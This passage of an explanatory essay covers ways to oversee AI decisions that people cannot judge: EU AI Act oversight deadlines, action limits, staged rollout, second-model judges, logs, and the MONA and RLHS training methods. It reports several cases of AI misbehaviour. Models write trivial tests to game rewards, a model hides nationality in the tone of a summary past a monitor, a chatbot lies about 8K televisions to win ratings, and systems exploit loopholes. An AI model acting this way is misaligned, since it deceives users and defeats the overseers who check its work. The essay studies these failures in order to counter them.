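- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, these include systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance and to slow progress in setting up national authorities. A table by the Luxembourg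 business federation FEDIL lists human oversight and automatic logging among the duties affected.

Someone who is unable to judge a decision can mostly meet these requirements if they are read literally. A person can learn a system's known weaknesses, notice that an output is unusual and press a stop button without knowing whether the output is right. For example, the commentator who thought someone had entered move 37 wrongly had noticed unexpected performance.

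The requirement to oversee a system "effectively" is harder to meet. If a reviewer's overrides are no better than random, the power to override doesn't reduce risk, even with a well-designed interface. But Article 14 asks for measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, which leaves room for safeguards that don't depend on judging each decision. For remote biometric identification, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This works because people can compare two faces, but they have no similar way to confirm a dose or a move when neither of them can tell whether it is right.

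### Limits set in advance

One such safeguard is to restrict what the system may do. People then have to judge only whether the worst action within the limits is tolerable, and they can do this before the system makes any decision. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper mainly about training, gives the example of a system that manages a data centre. Its operators could define a safe range of settings and let the system choose freely within it. A system that uses a computer might lack permission to permanently delete files.

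Tighter limits on a system's decisions reduce both the possible harm and the possible gain, because they rule out any brilliant decision outside them. If a hospital caps a drug at the largest dose its doctors normally give, the cap prevents gross overdoses, but it also keeps the system from showing that a larger dose would have saved someone.

Farquhar and colleagues consider limits sensible but think they work only where people know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to reach any given result. A system that can't delete a file may still be able to overwrite it with blanks. In a hospital, a cap on each dose doesn't prevent permitted doses from adding up to too much. Designers have to foresee more such routes as systems become more general.

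### Delay, staged rollout and simulation

Delay gives effects time to appear while people can still reverse the decision. An operator might use a system for 1,000 cases, wait for the results and only then extend it to more. The wait has to be at least as long as the effects take to appear. The AI Clinician's designers measured survival after 90 days, so an operator would learn little about that outcome from a one-month stage.

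Staging limits the damage of a blunder more dependably than it detects one. A stage of 1,000 cases will probably contain no example of a harm that occurs once in 10,000, but an operator who stops after the first 1,000 has still exposed far fewer people than one who starts with a million.

Waiting can also do harm. If a good system would save one more life per 1,000 patients, withholding it from 100,000 patients leads to about 100 more deaths. Some effects can't be reversed once they appear. A court can jail a released defendant again but can't undo a crime committed in the meantime. KataGo's win estimate stayed high until its ring of stones could no longer be saved, so an operator who relies on a system's own estimates for warning may act too late.

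A simulation can show effects sooner, without harming anyone. Backgammon rollouts worked well because the program had the exact rules and dice odds. Outside games, the simulator is a model built from limited data, and it can be as unrealistic as the rebuilt AI Clinician's simulated patients.

Like an estimate from old records, a simulation is least reliable for unusual decisions, which are the ones people most want to test. It can still help people decide, with little effort, whether to begin a small real trial.

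### A second system as judge

When people can't judge a decision, another AI system might be able to, but the theory section showed that a second judge helps only if it doesn't share the first one's errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much language models' errors overlap.

Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure has to remove agreement by chance. In its simplest form, it is

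similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they agree on 92% instead, the similarity is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Both are then wrong on 6% of the questions, so the second model repeats 60% of the first one's errors, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

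Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it. This is partly because better models resemble good judges and also deserve higher marks, but a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model as right 67% of the time, even though the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

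The researchers also compared 130 models, each with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, a second judge will help least when the systems are strongest and people most need help. A different design may not prevent this, since a few models with an unusual architecture didn't clearly break the pattern. Similarly, KataGo's researchers found that a new type of network was vulnerable to the same attack.

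The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of models available by early 2025. It is correlational, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse. It doesn't show how often a second model would miss a dangerous action by an agent.

The same study gives a reason to look for judges that make different mistakes, even if they are weaker. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already been trained on the task. This raised the larger models' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. The larger models improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. An operator choosing a second judge should therefore measure both its accuracy and how often it repeats the first system's known errors. Running a second system also uses more computing and produces more false alarms.

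### Logs for later review

A log can help prevent a harm from happening again, though it doesn't prevent the first one. It should record what information the system had, which options it evaluated, what it recommended, what the person did and which version of the system was running. If operators store the outcome separately, a reviewer can judge the decision without hindsight.

The bail study by Angelova and colleagues relied on such records. They had the algorithm's scores, its recommendations, the judges' decisions and copies of the reports the judges had read. Without the recommendations, nobody could have told an override from an ordinary release, and the court wouldn't know that most of its judges' overrides made matters worse.

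Logs take up storage and reviewers' time, and they reduce privacy somewhat because they hold details about the people affected. They also can't record what didn't happen, such as how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. To learn that, an institution has to vary some of its decisions, by assigning cases to reviewers at random or choosing randomly between two acceptable options.

### Rewarding outcomes or approved steps

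The arrangements so far leave the system unchanged, but its developers can also change which decisions it learns to make. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward. If the reward depends on the final outcome, the system may find plans that nobody would have thought of, as AlphaGo did, or loopholes, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

The alternative is to reward each step according to whether a person approves of it. Farquhar and colleagues developed a version called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. The two kinds of training aim at different totals:

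ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA: reward for this step + the approver's forecast of how useful it will prove

The system can still learn to plan ahead under MONA, but only in ways that make sense to the approver. It gains nothing from an early step that sets up a later trick, because the later reward no longer counts towards that step.

In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad programs could pass. When trained with MONA, it received a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on independent tests.

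In another experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and a second model that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. With MONA, changing the nationality did not change the decisions.

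The approver must not base the forecast on what actually happens. When the researchers replaced the forecast with the result of a fixed copy of the model finishing the loan decision, the hidden signals came back, because they influenced the copy too.

### What step-by-step approval gives up

A small invented example shows the cost of MONA. A system can choose among three plans:

| Plan | Measured outcome | Approver's forecast | True worth |
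|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brilliant | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Loophole | 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.0 |

Training on outcomes favours the loophole. MONA avoids it by favouring the ordinary plan, so no one has to detect the loophole. But the approver can't see the point of the brilliant plan either, so the system never learns it. If the measured outcome were always the true one, as in Go, using MONA would only lose value.

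Farquhar and colleagues accept this, and write that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to reach with MONA. A system trained this way could still surpass people, since evaluating a plan is easier than inventing one. It could learn a move that the approver had overlooked but would recognize as good once shown it, though it would miss moves whose point the approver still could not see.

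An approver could get help from a research team or a prediction market, which would widen the range of plans that win approval. But traders might correctly predict that a plan will score well without mentioning that it does so by exploiting a loophole.

MONA also doesn't prevent a trick that fits within one step. In the programming test, a model could write a program that contained the expected answers. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for people to evaluate, which gets harder as systems can do more in a single step. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of that time, which they thought people could still monitor and correct. Their experiments used small artificial tasks, so it remains unknown how much MONA would reduce a strong system's ability to do real work.

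### Showing the judge a simulated outcome

MONA relies on the approver's forecast, and a system can learn to influence that forecast. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports this in simulated shopping advice. The researchers trained chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training a model to produce answers that people rate highly, but used another language model in place of the people. As training went on, the ratings rose while customers' actual results got worse. One chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two televisions had it, when neither did.

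Their remedy is to show the rater a simulated outcome before the rater scores the chatbot's advice. The customer chooses a product, and a language model simulates what happens next. The chatbot's words can affect what the customer buys but not what the simulation shows about the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes, even if the simulation contains errors.

Liang and colleagues tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people, half of whom used each kind. Participants rated the advice from 1 to 5 when they made their decision. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their needs, and everyone rated the advice again.

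| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was −1 for a product that didn't meet the customer's needs and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scored 1. The first ratings were almost identical, which means people couldn't tell the better adviser from the worse one until they saw the results.

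Farquhar and colleagues thus disagree with Liang and colleagues about whether to use outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues argue that including outcomes in the reward brings back plans that nobody understands, so they would keep the judge's forecast and use other methods against flattery. Liang and colleagues see the forecast as the weak point and argue that a simulated outcome protects the judge from persuasion. Each group tested the failure it was worried about. Farquhar and colleagues used tricks spread over two or more steps, while Liang and colleagues used a single piece of advice. Neither result shows which danger would be greater in a system capable of both multi-step tricks and persuasion.

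Simulated hindsight could reward a brilliant decision that a person would have rejected, if the simulation predicts its effects correctly. If the simulation is wrong, it could reward a blunder just as strongly and make the rater more confident in approving it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may fail where causes interact over many stages. Their shop example was easy because the simulator only had to establish whether a television had the right resolution. For sepsis, a simulator would have to predict the effects of doses that doctors have hardly ever given, and a hospital with a simulator that good could use it to check the advice directly.
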